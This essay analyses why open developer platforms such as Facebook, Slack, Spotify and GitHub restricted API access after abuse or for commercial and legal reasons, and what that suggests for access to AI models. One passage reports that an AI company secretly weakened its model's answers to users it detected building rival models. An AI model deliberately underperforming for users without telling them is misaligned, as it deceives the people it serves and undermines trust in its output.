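# Why open developer platforms restricted access after abuse, and what that suggests for AI model APIs

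## What a developer platform is, and how access to one narrows

A developer platform is a service that outsiders can build on. Some platforms supply data, such as maps, songs or social media posts; others rent out computers, distribute apps or process payments. From the early 2000s, companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Twitter opened platforms to outside programmers and asked few questions about who they were or what they wanted to make. Many platform companies later restricted access, usually citing abuse. AI companies now sell the use of their models in much the same way, and they too have begun to give some customers more access than others. The history of the earlier platforms may therefore offer hints about who will be able to use the strongest models.

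Most platforms work through an application programming interface, or API, which lets outside software use a company's data or service. The software sends a request and gets an answer, both in a fixed format, whereas a person using a website reads and clicks.

The US space agency NASA runs a simple developer platform. A student could use it, without talking to anyone at NASA, to write a phone app that shows a new space photograph every morning. When someone opens the app, it sends a request to a web address that NASA has published for this purpose. NASA's computer sends back the photograph and its caption, which the app displays.

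If the app becomes popular, NASA wants the student to sign up for an API key, a string of characters that the app attaches to each request. Google Cloud's *API Keys Overview* shows the typical form, which is the web address of the data followed by a question mark, "key=" and the string. Oregon State University's *What is an API key?* defines the key as a code that identifies the calling program. The company learns little from it about the person behind the program, but it can now count the program's requests. NASA allows each key 1,000 requests an hour by default and blocks a key that goes over until an hour has passed.

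This access is self-serve, meaning anyone can get it by signing up, with no human review. It is also general-purpose, because the student does not have to state or prove a particular purpose to get it.

### Why companies open platforms

Outsiders build things the company would not have built, and those things attract users. *How APIs Create Growth by Inverting the Firm* (Benzell, Hersh and Van Alstyne, 2023) describes how Amazon released an API in 2002 that let other websites show its product listings. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said, "We can't wait to see how they're going to surprise us," and the programme drew more than 25,000 users in its first year. In *The Second Wave of the API-first Economy*, an engineer who worked on the API at Heroku, a company that hosts other people's software, recalls that a developer nobody there had met used it to build Heroku's first iPhone app without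 asking the company for anything.

Opening an API to outside developers can raise a company's value considerably. Benzell and colleagues compared 177 listed companies that opened public APIs with similar companies that did not. Two years after opening, the companies with public APIs had market values 12.9% higher than the comparison would predict, and over 16 years the gap reached 38.7%. APIs kept for internal use brought no clear gain, which suggests that the value came from the outside developers. The direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages, because two vendors of API tools helped fund the research and companies that open APIs probably differ from the rest in ways that statistics cannot fully adjust for.

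Platforms also had a commercial reason to ask developers few questions. Developers want to experiment without negotiating first, and some would rather not describe their plans to a company that might copy them. That worry was reasonable, because Amazon used its partners' sales data to move into 3% of their top-selling products.

A company that asks developers few questions cannot easily tell honest ones from malicious ones. Benzell and colleagues found that in the two years after a company opened an API, the odds of a data breach through a "malicious insider", a category that often means a stolen or forged API key, rose almost sevenfold. This evidence of danger is real but rather narrow, because it rests on only 44 incidents and breaches overall did not measurably rise.

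An API also gives the company a way to enforce its rules. Instead of relying on developers to obey a published rule, the company can change the API so that apps that break the rule stop working. Van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues (2021), in *The Technicity of Platform Governance*, traced how Facebook's APIs grew from a simple programming tool into a system for enforcing the company's policies and data strategy.

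### How access narrows

A restriction is any change that makes access harder, costlier, narrower or conditional. The usual kinds, roughly from mild to severe, are these:

| Restriction | How it works |
|---|---|
| Rate limit | The company caps how many requests a program can make in a minute, an hour or a day. |
| Narrower permissions | The program keeps its access but can reach fewer kinds of data, or do less with them. |
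| Review of each app | Staff examine an app before it gets access, or before it gets more than a minimum. |
| Identity check | Developers must prove who they are. A know-your-customer check (KYC) often also covers what they intend to do. |
| Access tiers | The company creates levels of access, each with its own permissions and its own conditions of entry. |
| Prices that exclude small users | The company charges enough that hobbyists, researchers and small firms give up. |
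| Removal | The company withdraws a function or closes the API altogether. |

The order is only rough, because how much a restriction limits access depends largely on the numbers. Rate limits are mostly mild at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* lists a limit of 60 requests an hour for anonymous callers and 5,000 for anyone who signs in, which encourages people to open an account.

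Slack, the workplace chat service, used the same tool much more forcefully. In May 2025 it slowed down apps that developers sell outside its Marketplace, the store where Slack reviews each app before listing it. Under Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), a newly installed app of this kind can request past messages once a minute and gets at most 15 messages each time. At that rate, a channel with 10,000 messages takes about eleven hours to read. An app that a customer built for its own use can fetch the same channel in ten requests, in under a minute. A product that depends on reading a company's history is close to useless at the slower speed, so its maker has to submit it for review, even though Slack did not ban unreviewed apps.

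Permissions are a less visible way to narrow access. Apps get Facebook's data through them, and *The governance of Facebook Platform*, a study using almost two million archived developer pages, describes them as an increasingly important means of control.

Google has recently introduced identity checks for developers on Android, its phone software. It wants to stop malicious developers from "hiding behind anonymity" (Forsythe, *Android developer verification*, 2026). The checks took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 (Keverenge, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, 2026). *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the worldwide expansion in January 2027. Google made an exception for students and hobbyists, who can share an app with up to 20 devices without showing a government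 document or paying a fee.

Spotify, the music streaming service, has combined several kinds of restriction. Apps in its upper tier can serve any number of people, but since May 2025 only organisations can apply for that tier. According to Spotify's *Quota modes*, they must already have at least 250,000 monthly users and pass a review that can take six weeks. In February 2026 Spotify tightened the lower tier too. According to its *Update on Developer Access and Platform Security* (2026), developers in that tier must have a paid Spotify account and are limited to one app with five users, down from 25. Spotify also removed some functions, including one that returned an artist's top tracks, according to its *Web API Changelog* (2026).

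Spotify later eased some of these restrictions. In March, after developers complained, it postponed removing functions from existing apps. In July it raised the limit from one app to 25 (Spotify, *Web API quota updates for Development Mode*, 2026), although all of a developer's apps now share a single allowance of requests.

### Trigger, cause and result

What triggered a restriction, why the company wanted it, and whether it worked are different questions, and each needs its own evidence. Companies usually give a reason when they announce a restriction, and it is easy to mistake that reason for an answer to all three.

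The trigger is the event that immediately preceded the restriction, and dates are often enough to identify it. The cause is whatever the company would not have acted without. It is much harder to establish, partly because outsiders seldom see the internal discussion and partly because a scandal can give a company the occasion to do something it already wanted to do. Judging whether a restriction worked requires knowing how much abuse there was before and after, and how much of it moved to another service (displacement).

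Slack and Zulip give very different reasons for Slack's rate limit. Slack wrote that more powerful AI had made access to customers' data riskier, and that apps it had not vetted could copy out large amounts of sensitive conversation. Zulip's *Who owns your Slack history* (2025) argues that Salesforce, which owns Slack, believes AI is the future and wants to control the data that AI products need. Zulip makes a competing chat program, so it has good reason to assume bad motives, but it fairly asks why Slack did not just warn customers about unreviewed apps and let them decide.

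The details of the rule do not show whether Slack wanted to protect customers or to keep hold of their message history, and it could easily have wanted both. Slack did not slow unreviewed apps that customers had already installed. That is odd if those apps were an urgent danger, though Slack may only have wanted to avoid breaking tools that people relied on. It also announced a search API, then open to selected partners, that lets an app query messages without storing them. This is safer for customers, but it also keeps the stored history under Slack's control.

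Sometimes a company gives both kinds of reason itself. In *Updating the Criteria for Web API Extended Access* (2025), Spotify said that over 95% of applications for its upper tier fell short of basic security, privacy and licensing standards, and that some uses no longer fitted its "evolving business needs". The 95% figure describes applications, so it does not show how many approved apps had done any harm. Spotify cited advances in automation and AI for the further cuts of February 2026 but named no incident, so no specific trigger is known.

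Even a well-designed limit can look more effective than it is. GitHub limits anonymous requests to 60 an hour per internet address, so someone who controls a thousand addresses can make 60,000 requests an hour without any address exceeding the limit.

### Who can bear the cost

A restriction may shut out the people it targets, or may only make them spend more to get around it. Honest developers face the same barrier, often with less money and less practice at evasion. In a post on Spotify's forum, *Extended Quota Mode Request*, the developer of a music trivia game called TrackLine describes a finished app that cannot launch because only five people may use it. To have the limit lifted, the app needs 250,000 monthly users, which it cannot reach while the limit is in place.

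End users lose apps they liked, or never see apps that developers could not release. Researchers can lose access to data. Facebook and Twitter severely restricted access after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an app had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. Van der Vlist and colleagues note that these restrictions, though meant to counter abuse, hampered academic work on abuse, hate speech and disinformation.

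A platform that restricts access pays for reviewers and loses some of what outsiders would have built. Its rivals may lose data that their products depend on, as Zulip fears, or they may gain the developers and customers who leave the platform.

### How the cases were chosen

Social networks, cloud hosts, email and text messaging services, app stores, card networks and banks make a useful comparison with AI because each gave outsiders broad access and later restricted it. Selecting cases by their outcome is a serious weakness, though. A platform that suffered abuse and stayed open attracts less attention, since there is no announcement to report and no crowd of angry developers. These cases can therefore show how restriction happens and whom it burdens, but not how often abuse leads to it.

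Closure may not be the normal outcome for an open API. Benzell and colleagues checked what had become of the 40 public APIs most central to the network of apps that connect them. By 2020, one had shut down, two had been replaced by similar APIs, and five had lost significant functions. The other 32 had undergone none of these changes. However, the count leaves out higher prices and identity checks, ends before the restrictions at Slack and Spotify, and does not separate platforms that suffered abuse from those that did not.

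GitHub is the best candidate for a platform that stayed largely open after abuse. When it saw a rise in scraping, the automated copying of data in bulk, it tightened limits on anonymous callers and left higher limits for those who sign in (*Updated rate limits for unauthenticated requests*, 2025). *The Second Wave of the API-first Economy* counts GitHub among the APIs that "stayed quite open", but notes that its limits also hamper heavy, legitimate use. NASA is a weaker candidate because there is little to abuse in free public data.

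The same engineer thinks that APIs survived best on platforms whose users were paying developers. If that is right, GitHub may have stayed open because of how it earns its money, regardless of how much abuse it suffered. AI companies also charge developers for their APIs, and in that respect they resemble GitHub more than Facebook.

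## Three explanations of why platforms restrict access

Writers on open platforms explain restrictions in three main ways. Some think that abuse leaves a company little choice. Others think that a company restricts access once openness is no longer profitable, and that abuse is only the occasion for doing so. A third group points to the laws, regulators and business partners that hold a company responsible for what its customers do. Each explanation implies something about when restrictions come, whom they affect and whether companies later lift them, so the record of past platforms can support or weaken it.

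### Abuse forces the change

The best-known version of this explanation is in law professor Jonathan Zittrain's *The Generative Internet* (2006). The article is about personal computers and the internet, but much of its reasoning applies to APIs. Zittrain calls a system "generative" when people unconnected to its maker can build on it and distribute the results to a large audience. A personal computer runs almost any program its owner installs, and the internet delivers new programs in seconds. This openness also lets in malicious programs. A company cannot eliminate that danger without also eliminating the openness, because nobody can tell in advance which strangers will build something useful.

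Zittrain had to explain why the internet had nevertheless stayed open for decades. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers by guessing passwords and exploiting a known flaw. It reached between 1,000 and 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. Prosecutors charged Morris, engineers called for better ethics among programmers, and the US Defense Department set up a centre to send out security warnings, but nobody redesigned the network. This was partly because so many separate groups owned its computers and partly because a real cure would have destroyed what made it useful.

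Luck then protected the internet through the 1990s. Most virus writers did it for fun and caused no deliberate damage, and home computers were online only briefly. By the early 2000s, home computers had permanent connections and criminals had found ways to make money from viruses. In 2003, a researcher connected a computer set up to look like a badly configured mail server. Spammers found it within ten hours, and over the next 66 hours they tried to send 229,468 different messages through it to more than three million addresses.

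In *The Future of the Internet*, Zittrain (2008) argues that attacks close systems indirectly, by worrying consumers. He thinks regulators and established technology companies already had reasons to want more control but held back while consumers were content. Consumers "hold the key" because they buy the products and many of them vote. He expects them to prefer a safer device that runs only approved programs once they are worried enough. They had already accepted one in TiVo, a television recorder that was an ordinary computer inside but ran only its maker's software. A single disaster or a long series of smaller ones could cause the shift, which he describes as a mass demand for lockdown. He hopes to avoid it by getting users to help police open systems, as Wikipedia's volunteers do.

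A developer platform should close faster than the internet, because one company controls it. Zittrain's article gives the example of the American telephone network in the early 1970s. Hobbyists discovered that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the exact tone that controlled long-distance lines, which let them make free calls. Because AT&T owned the network, it could rebuild it so that sounds on the line no longer controlled anything. A company that runs an API has similar control, but this also weakens the argument as an explanation of API restrictions. The company can close its platform overnight without frightened consumers demanding it, and may do so for its own reasons.

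David Post, another law professor, allows for such reasons in his summary of the argument. He says security fears make consumers and regulators demand a safer product, which companies are only too happy to provide. Abuse may therefore be necessary even for restrictions that the company welcomes.

#### The argument applied to AI

Writers on AI have changed the argument by recommending that developers restrict access before abuse happens. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that an AI model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer who publishes the file loses control over how the model is used. Withholding part of the file rarely helps, because users then have either too little to run the model or enough to run it for any purpose. For example, Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce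 text, because its replies were often offensive. Anyone who found substitute code online could still run it.

Shevlane's alternative is to keep the model on the developer's computers and let people send it requests. The developer can then decide who uses the model and for what, and can stop users from retraining it to remove those limits. The developer can also withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous, which would be impossible if the model's files had been published.

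The obvious objection to offering a model only through an API is that it puts a company in charge of a powerful technology that it also wants to sell. Shevlane concedes that OpenAI restricted GPT-3, its 2020 language model, in this way partly for commercial reasons. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power as widely as people assume, because people who can use the model freely still have no say in how others use it. His reply is fair in principle, but the company sets the rules until a government or an independent body takes over, and Shevlane does not show that either will.

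A company that restricts access in advance also has to decide how much legitimate use to give up. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and propose two ratios for judging it:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

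Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented for each dollar of legitimate value lost. The restriction is worthwhile if this product is above 1, ignoring the cost of running it.

Suppose people use a model legitimately 100,000 times, with a benefit of $10 each time, and misuse it 100 times, with a harm of $5,000 each time. Misuse does $500,000 of harm against $1 million of benefit, so the value ratio is 0.5. Shutting the model down would block all misuse and all legitimate use, so the targetedness ratio is 1 and the product of the two ratios is 0.5. The shutdown would therefore lose twice as much benefit as the harm it prevents. A filter that blocks 60% of misuses and 3% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 20 and a product of 10. It prevents $300,000 of harm and costs $30,000 of legitimate use.

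Real screening tools can be much worse than this. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text that caught 26% of it and had a false positive rate of 9%, so its detection rate was less than three times its false positive rate. They accept that limits on what a technology can do are often blunt, and that societies mostly deal with harm by punishing it afterwards. The case for limits is stronger where punishment and defence would come too late, where the harm is very large, or where honest users would hardly notice the limits.

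Their examples show that the case for filtering depends on the kind of misuse. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in drug-discovery software so that it looked for toxic molecules. Within a few hours, running on an old laptop, it listed more than 40,000, and it predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Few drug developers need such a list, so a filter on toxic results would hinder few of them, and a review process could give access to the researchers who do need it. Fraudulent emails are much less suited to filtering because they look like marketing emails, and a model that refused to write either would annoy many honest people.

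#### What the abuse explanation predicts

If abuse forces platforms to restrict access, the restrictions should follow a rise in abuse or good evidence that serious misuse is coming. They should fall on the functions that are easiest to misuse and on the users the company knows least about, whether or not those users compete with it. Users who pass a review should keep their access.

This explanation is less clear about whether companies will later relax their restrictions. By Anderljung and Hazell's reasoning, a company should relax them as its filters improve, because it can then stop the same misuse while burdening honest users less. Zittrain's version suggests that restrictions will last. Zittrain (2009), in *Law and Technology*, calls the open computing of the previous thirty years an anomaly, and people who are used to a safe, closed product have little reason to ask for a more open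 but less safe one.

Evidence that misuse is coming is hard for outsiders to check. Anderljung and Hazell point out that methods of catching misuse often work best when few people know the details, just as speed cameras work best when drivers don't know where they are. A company with a sound reason for secrecy may therefore publish much the same vague statement as one with a pretext.

### Commercial interest decides

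The venture capitalist Chris Dixon describes a predictable life cycle for platforms in *Why decentralization matters* (2018). A new platform does all it can to attract outside developers. As it grows, it gains power over them because they cannot easily reach the same users elsewhere. Once most potential users have joined, the easiest way for the company to keep growing is to take more data from users and compete with the developers it attracted. Dixon writes that this feels like a "bait-and-switch" to developers. His examples include how Facebook treated the game maker Zynga and how Twitter treated companies that made alternative Twitter apps.

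Dixon also questions whether closing a platform helps fight abuse. After Twitter shut out outside developers, it worked on its spam alone, whereas hundreds of companies worked on email spam because they knew no single owner could change the rules of email and ruin their business. This challenges the abuse explanation, but Dixon gives no figures for spam on either system. The essay also recommends networks built on cryptocurrency, in which Dixon's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests.

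The writer Cory Doctorow gives a similar account, which he calls "enshittification". A platform is good to its users until they find it hard to leave, then favours its business customers at the users' expense, and finally takes what it can from both. He thinks companies always have the motive to do this, and act on it when competitors, regulators, their own staff and tools for getting round their rules no longer hold them back. If so, a platform might restrict developers' access long after its growth had slowed, or well before.

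Economists have explained similar behaviour without assuming bad faith. In a 2010 study of handheld computers, Kevin Boudreau distinguished between letting outsiders build on a system and giving up control of it. Letting outsiders build was associated with up to five times as much development of new devices, while giving up control was associated with a much smaller increase. If that holds for other platforms, a company can get most of the benefit of openness while keeping the power to withdraw access.

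Marshall Van Alstyne, who also worked on the study of public APIs, and Geoffrey Parker have modelled how open a platform should be and how long developers should keep exclusive rights to what they build on it. A more closed platform lets its owner charge more but gives developers less to work with. The owner may benefit from absorbing a developer's invention into the platform after a time, because all the other developers can then build on it. This may increase innovation overall, even if the original developer sees it as theft. But developers in the model know beforehand how long their rights will last, and Dixon complains that developers on real platforms don't.

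#### Slack's terms of 2025

Slack is a useful test of the commercial explanation because no known misuse scandal preceded its restrictions. When Slack limited the request rate for unreviewed apps, it also changed its API terms. According to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025), the new terms prohibit exporting messages in bulk, keeping lasting copies or indexes of them, and using them in large language models. Many customers had relied on apps that did these things. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) also made the Marketplace the only permitted channel for selling apps.

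The terms affected companies such as Glean, whose product searches a business's data and answers questions about it. McLaughlin and Palazzolo reported in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that Slack had blocked other software firms from storing messages even when the customer agreed. Glean told its customers that the change would make it harder to use their own data with the AI product of their choice, according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025).

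Slack has a better security argument than its critics tend to admit. It points out that bulk copying can undermine controls such as private channel membership. If an outside company copies messages into its own index and handles permissions badly, an employee could search for a colleague's name and find a private discussion about that colleague's dismissal. A security review when the app is first listed might not catch this.

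Even so, the new terms apply to all apps, including those that have passed Slack's review. An app maker can meet every security requirement for the Marketplace and still not be allowed to keep an index. Slack's owner, Salesforce, sells AI products that benefit from the same data. Slack was already concerned about competition in 2022, when its API terms barred developers from using the API to "replicate or compete with" its services.

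The dates fit both explanations. Slack's *Terms & Policy Archives* lists versions of the API terms from 2015, 2020, September 2022 and May 2025, so the May 2025 terms were the first revision since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By then, AI had made bulk copies of workplace conversations more dangerous, as Slack argued, and also more valuable.

An earlier version of Slack's announcement (2025) also applied the rate limit to apps that customers had already installed, first from September 2025 and then from March 2026. Slack later exempted those apps from the limit, but this gave their makers only limited relief because the new terms, including the ban on lasting copies, still applied to the apps from 30 June 2025.

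Slack also doesn't fully fit the idea that APIs survive where users pay. *The Second Wave of the API-first Economy* lists Slack, Stripe and Twilio (the last two sell payment and messaging services) as platforms with paying users where people still expected an API. But Glean competes with Slack for some of the money businesses spend on it. Users' payments may protect a developer only as long as its product does not compete with the platform's.

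Andrusko (2025), in *The API Battleground*, sees Slack as an early example of a wider trend. He lists privacy rules, the platforms' own AI plans and a wish to shut out rivals as typical motives, without ranking them. He expects platforms to wear developers down with rate limits, fees and slow reviews, because customers would strongly oppose a complete block. Some banks tried to block Plaid, a service that connects bank accounts to financial apps, and in many cases found that customers would rather leave the bank than give up the app. Andrusko works at the same investment firm as Dixon and has met hundreds of AI start-ups that depend on other companies' data, so he sees the issue mainly from their perspective.

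#### Ng's criticism of Anthropic

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, made a similar argument about AI models in June 2026, shortly after the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5. Ng considered the model's limits on hacking and biological weapons well justified, but objected to a restriction on using it to develop competing language models. At first, Anthropic had secretly weakened the model's answers to people it detected doing such work. After protests, it agreed to tell them but kept the restriction. Ng concluded that Anthropic had used safety arguments to hinder possible competitors, and that such sudden changes made developers doubt whether they could build on any one company's model.

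Commercial platforms restrict competitors, with or without a safety argument. Ng asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to use its tools to write competing software. He meant the example to sound far-fetched, but Slack's 2022 terms contained a roughly similar rule.

The choice of target fits Ng's explanation, but it does not rule out Anthropic's, that rapid progress by others is unsafe in itself. A company that sincerely believed this would restrict much the same people. If Anthropic gives access after a review to academics who study language models and have nothing to sell, but not to commercial rivals, Ng's explanation becomes much more likely.

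#### What the commercial explanation predicts

If platforms restrict access for commercial reasons, they are likely to do so when growth slows, when they launch products that compete with their developers' products, or when their data suddenly becomes more valuable. The abuse they cite may be years old. The restrictions are likely to fall on competitors and on users who bring in little money, including harmless ones, and to spare the platforms' own products and favoured partners.

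Restrictions should also ease when openness becomes profitable again. *The Second Wave of the API-first Economy* predicts this will happen because people will increasingly choose banks, shops and other services that their AI assistants can operate for them. It predicts much less openness from advertising-funded platforms and from monopolies, whose customers cannot leave.

Outsiders can nearly always find some way in which a restriction benefits the company, so finding one is weak evidence for this explanation unless the company acted when the benefit appeared or restricted access more than security required. The abuse explanation has the opposite problem, because outsiders struggle to confirm a secret danger.

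### Liability and outside pressure decide

A company may turn away customers it would like to keep because others will penalize it for the harm that a few customers do. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor mainly profited from, but might have prevented. Lawyers call this gatekeeper liability. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper controls something the wrongdoer needs, such as an auditor's signature, and the threat of a penalty gives the gatekeeper a reason to withhold it. Lawmakers find this approach attractive when wrongdoers are hard to find or too poor to pay. Platform companies are convenient gatekeepers because they are easy to find, have money, and can switch off an API key in seconds.

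Regulators can also make a company act as an inspector. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes rules that require firms to reserve a contractual right to inspect the businesses they deal with, and to put pressure on those that break the law. This lets regulators with few staff oversee many more businesses. Van Loo warns that badly designed rules also create a large area of unaccountable power. A developer who loses access this way may find that the company and the regulator each hold the other responsible.

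Zittrain also foresaw this pressure, and expected governments to call on intermediaries to supervise their users simply because the intermediaries could. Another law professor, Randal Picker, had proposed making it legally risky to release software that might help people infringe copyright unless the maker kept the power to change it later. Zittrain objected that such a rule would push software makers to keep control they might otherwise give up. He preferred to scale liability to control, so that a company that left its system open would be liable for less. That could reward openness, but it could also speed up closure, because a company that begins to review apps becomes responsible for the ones it approves and then has reason to approve fewer.

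Platforms can face pressure without being sued. Anderljung and Hazell recall that in September 2022 US congresswoman Anna Eshoo called for an investigation into misuse of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released only a month earlier. Governments can also restrict access directly, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it required licences for foreign nationals to use two of Anthropic's models.

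#### How a small risk excludes a whole class

Suppose a payment company has 10,000 customers of a certain kind, each of whom brings in $300 a year. One of them will use the service for a crime that costs the company $5 million in fines and compensation, but the company cannot tell which one. The expected loss from the crime is $500 per customer, so the company loses an average of $200 a year on each, or $2 million in all. It therefore drops the whole class, a practice banks call de-risking, even though 9,999 of the 10,000 customers are innocent.

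The decision depends heavily on who bears the loss. If the law left the loss with the victims, the company would make $3 million a year from the same people and keep all of them as customers. A change in the law could therefore lead the company to restrict access to a completely open service, even if the number of criminals stayed the same.

Better information can let a company keep its innocent customers. Suppose an identity check costs $50 per applicant, catches 70% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants. Average revenue would fall to about $285 and the expected loss to $150, leaving a profit of about $85 per applicant after the cost of the check, so the company would have a reason to keep the class and check everyone in it. If customers bring in only $100 a year, the same check still leaves a loss, and the company drops them anyway. A customer who brings in $10,000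 is worth keeping without any check. The company therefore drops small customers first, even if they are no more dangerous than large ones.

A decision that makes sense for the company may still be bad for everyone else. If the service is worth $600 a year to each of the 10,000 customers, dropping them all to prevent $5 million of harm destroys $6 million of value, ignoring the cost of running the service. If the criminal moves to another company, the harm still happens.

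Companies that are liable for abuse can invest in preventing it rather than exclude customers. Anderljung and Hazell point to the American law that lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. Ordinary cardholders are profitable and a bank can see every payment they make, so banks generally have more reason to catch fraud than to turn cardholders away. Companies are more likely to exclude customers who bring in little revenue and whose activity they cannot see.

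#### What the liability explanation predicts

If platforms restrict access to avoid liability, restrictions should follow a new law, a fine, a lawsuit or a threat from an important business partner, and may come before a new law takes effect. They should cover whole categories of customer, especially those that bring in little money and carry a small chance of an enormous loss. Companies subject to the same law should act at about the same time even if their businesses differ, and a company that operates in several countries may restrict access in only some of them. A fall in abuse would not be enough to reverse the restrictions if the penalty for the next case remained as severe, but legal protection for companies that carry out reasonable checks might well be enough.

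### How to tell the explanations apart

The sum in the payment example can hold all three explanations. A company keeps a class of customers as long as

r > p × L

where r is what a customer is worth to the company in a year, p is the chance that the customer does serious harm, and L is the part of the resulting loss that the company bears. Abuse raises p. New laws and outside pressure raise L. Commercial change lowers r, for instance when a developer that used to attract users begins to take sales from the platform instead.

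| | Abuse | Commercial interest | Liability and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After abuse rises, or on good evidence that it will | When growth slows, a rival product launches or data gains value | After a law, fine, lawsuit or threat from a partner |
| Targets | Risky functions and unknown users | Competitors and users who bring in little | Whole categories with a small chance of a huge loss |
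| Reversal | When screening improves, if at all | When openness pays again | When the rule or the penalty changes |

The delay between the abuse and the restriction is often the most informative evidence of why a platform restricted access. If a company tolerated a problem for years and then acted in the month it launched a competing product or a new law passed, the abuse was probably not decisive. A restriction within days of a scandal is weaker evidence that the abuse was decisive than it seems, because a scandal also brings threats from regulators.

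Another way to distinguish the explanations is to look for harmless users who were shut out and risky ones who were not. If a platform excludes a competitor that passes every security check, that suggests commercial interest. Excluding a harmless small business that competes with nobody, but belongs to a category regulators dislike, suggests concern about liability.

Prices need more careful interpretation. If anyone who pays can get the same data without a review, the company is probably not very worried about what buyers will do with it. But a small fee can deter bulk abuse, since a spammer with 10,000 accounts has to pay it 10,000 times. A fee that only a large company can afford is harder to justify as a defence against abuse.

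Comparing companies can also help distinguish the explanations. When several firms that make money in different ways adopt the same rule at about the same time, they are more likely to be responding to a shared legal threat or wave of abuse than to business plans that happen to coincide. Comparing countries with different laws may then show which of the two was the cause, provided the abuse is similar in each country.

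Some restrictions will have more than one cause. Because p and L multiply, a modest rise in abuse that hardly matters to a company bearing none of the loss may ruin one that bears all of it. The commercial explanation is the strongest of the three for Slack, because there is no known incident or new law and the value of its data had clearly changed. Slack could weaken that explanation by letting reviewed apps keep an index once they had shown that they respect private channel membership.

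## What set off the restrictions at Facebook, Twitter and Reddit

Facebook, Twitter and Reddit each let outside programmers read much of what people posted, and each later made that access conditional or expensive. Abuse led to some of these restrictions. But Facebook announced its most important one almost four years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and the prices that Twitter and Reddit set in 2023 affected many developers who had not abused their access.

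### Facebook and the data of friends

Facebook opened its platform in 2007 and released the first version of its Graph API in April 2010. When someone logged in to a quiz or game with a Facebook account, a box listed the data the app requested, and the person clicked to agree. The app then received a token, a string of characters representing that consent, and attached it to its requests. Some permissions covered the person's friends. An app with the "friends_photos" permission, for example, could fetch a list of the person's friends and then their photos. The friends were not shown a consent box and might never have heard of the app.

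In November 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, complained that Facebook users who set their information to "Friends Only" were still sharing it with any app those friends used. Facebook settled, agreeing to get consent before passing on people's data and to let outside auditors check its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. It then continued to give apps data about users' friends. Richard Allan, a Facebook vice president, later told the UK House of Commons' DCMS Committee, which was investigating disinformation, that the company had believed its controls amounted to consent.

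Facebook announced on 30 April 2014 that it would end apps' access to data about users' friends. Spehar (2014) explained in *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0* that people were often surprised when a friend shared their information with an app. Version 2.0 removed the permissions for friends' data, and an app that asked for someone's friend list now got only the friends who also used the app, according to App Developer Magazine. Facebook also introduced Login Review, in which its staff had to approve any permission beyond a person's public profile, email address and friend list. New apps had to follow these rules at once, while existing apps had until 30 April 2015.

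The change also seems to have been good for business. *What to Expect on April 30* (Cross, 2015) reported that Facebook had reviewed more than 40,000 apps, and that apps using the new login requested half as many permissions on average. The share of people who completed the login was 11 percentage points higher than before.

Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, had a company that ran a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife". Under Facebook's old rules, the quiz collected the profiles of about 270,000 users and tens of millions of their friends, according to Bastos and Walker. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

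Facebook eventually put the total at up to 87 million people, or about 320 for every person who took the quiz. This is an upper limit. Facebook had no logs from the period, so it calculated the largest number of friends the quiz takers could have had. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the true figure "very well could be less", according to AdExchanger's *Zuck Speaks*. TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* puts the number in the United States at about 70.5 million.

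Three senior managers at Facebook exchanged emails about the harvesting in 2015, before the Guardian reported it on 11 December that year. The public outcry came only in March 2018, almost three years after Facebook had closed the route Kogan used.

### Why Facebook cut off friends' data

Much of the evidence on motive comes from a lawsuit against Facebook. Six4Three, which made the app Pikinis, sued in 2015 after losing access to data about users' friends, and obtained internal Facebook emails that the court then sealed. In November 2018 the UK Parliament's DCMS Committee ordered Six4Three's founder to hand over the emails while he was in London on business. The committee published 250 pages on 5 December 2018 and a further selection on 18 February 2019, according to UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*. A fuller leak in 2019 ran to about 7,000 pages, according to The Zuckerberg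 Files' *Six4Three v Facebook Sealed Exhibits* (2022).

The emails show Zuckerberg working out how to make money from developers well before the 2014 announcement. On 7 October 2012 he suggested a model in which "Reading anything, including friends, costs a lot of money", perhaps 10 cents per user a year. At that rate, an app with five million users would have owed $500,000 a year. Developers could pay off what they owed by buying Facebook's advertising or using its payment system.

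Later that month he wrote that he was "getting more on board with locking down some parts of platform", including friends' data. He thought that unless Facebook limited what developers got for free, it could get them to pay only by offering payment and advertising services. He was less worried about misuse, and could not think of a case in which data had leaked from one developer to another and caused Facebook a real problem. Roughly that kind of leak later happened with Kogan's quiz.

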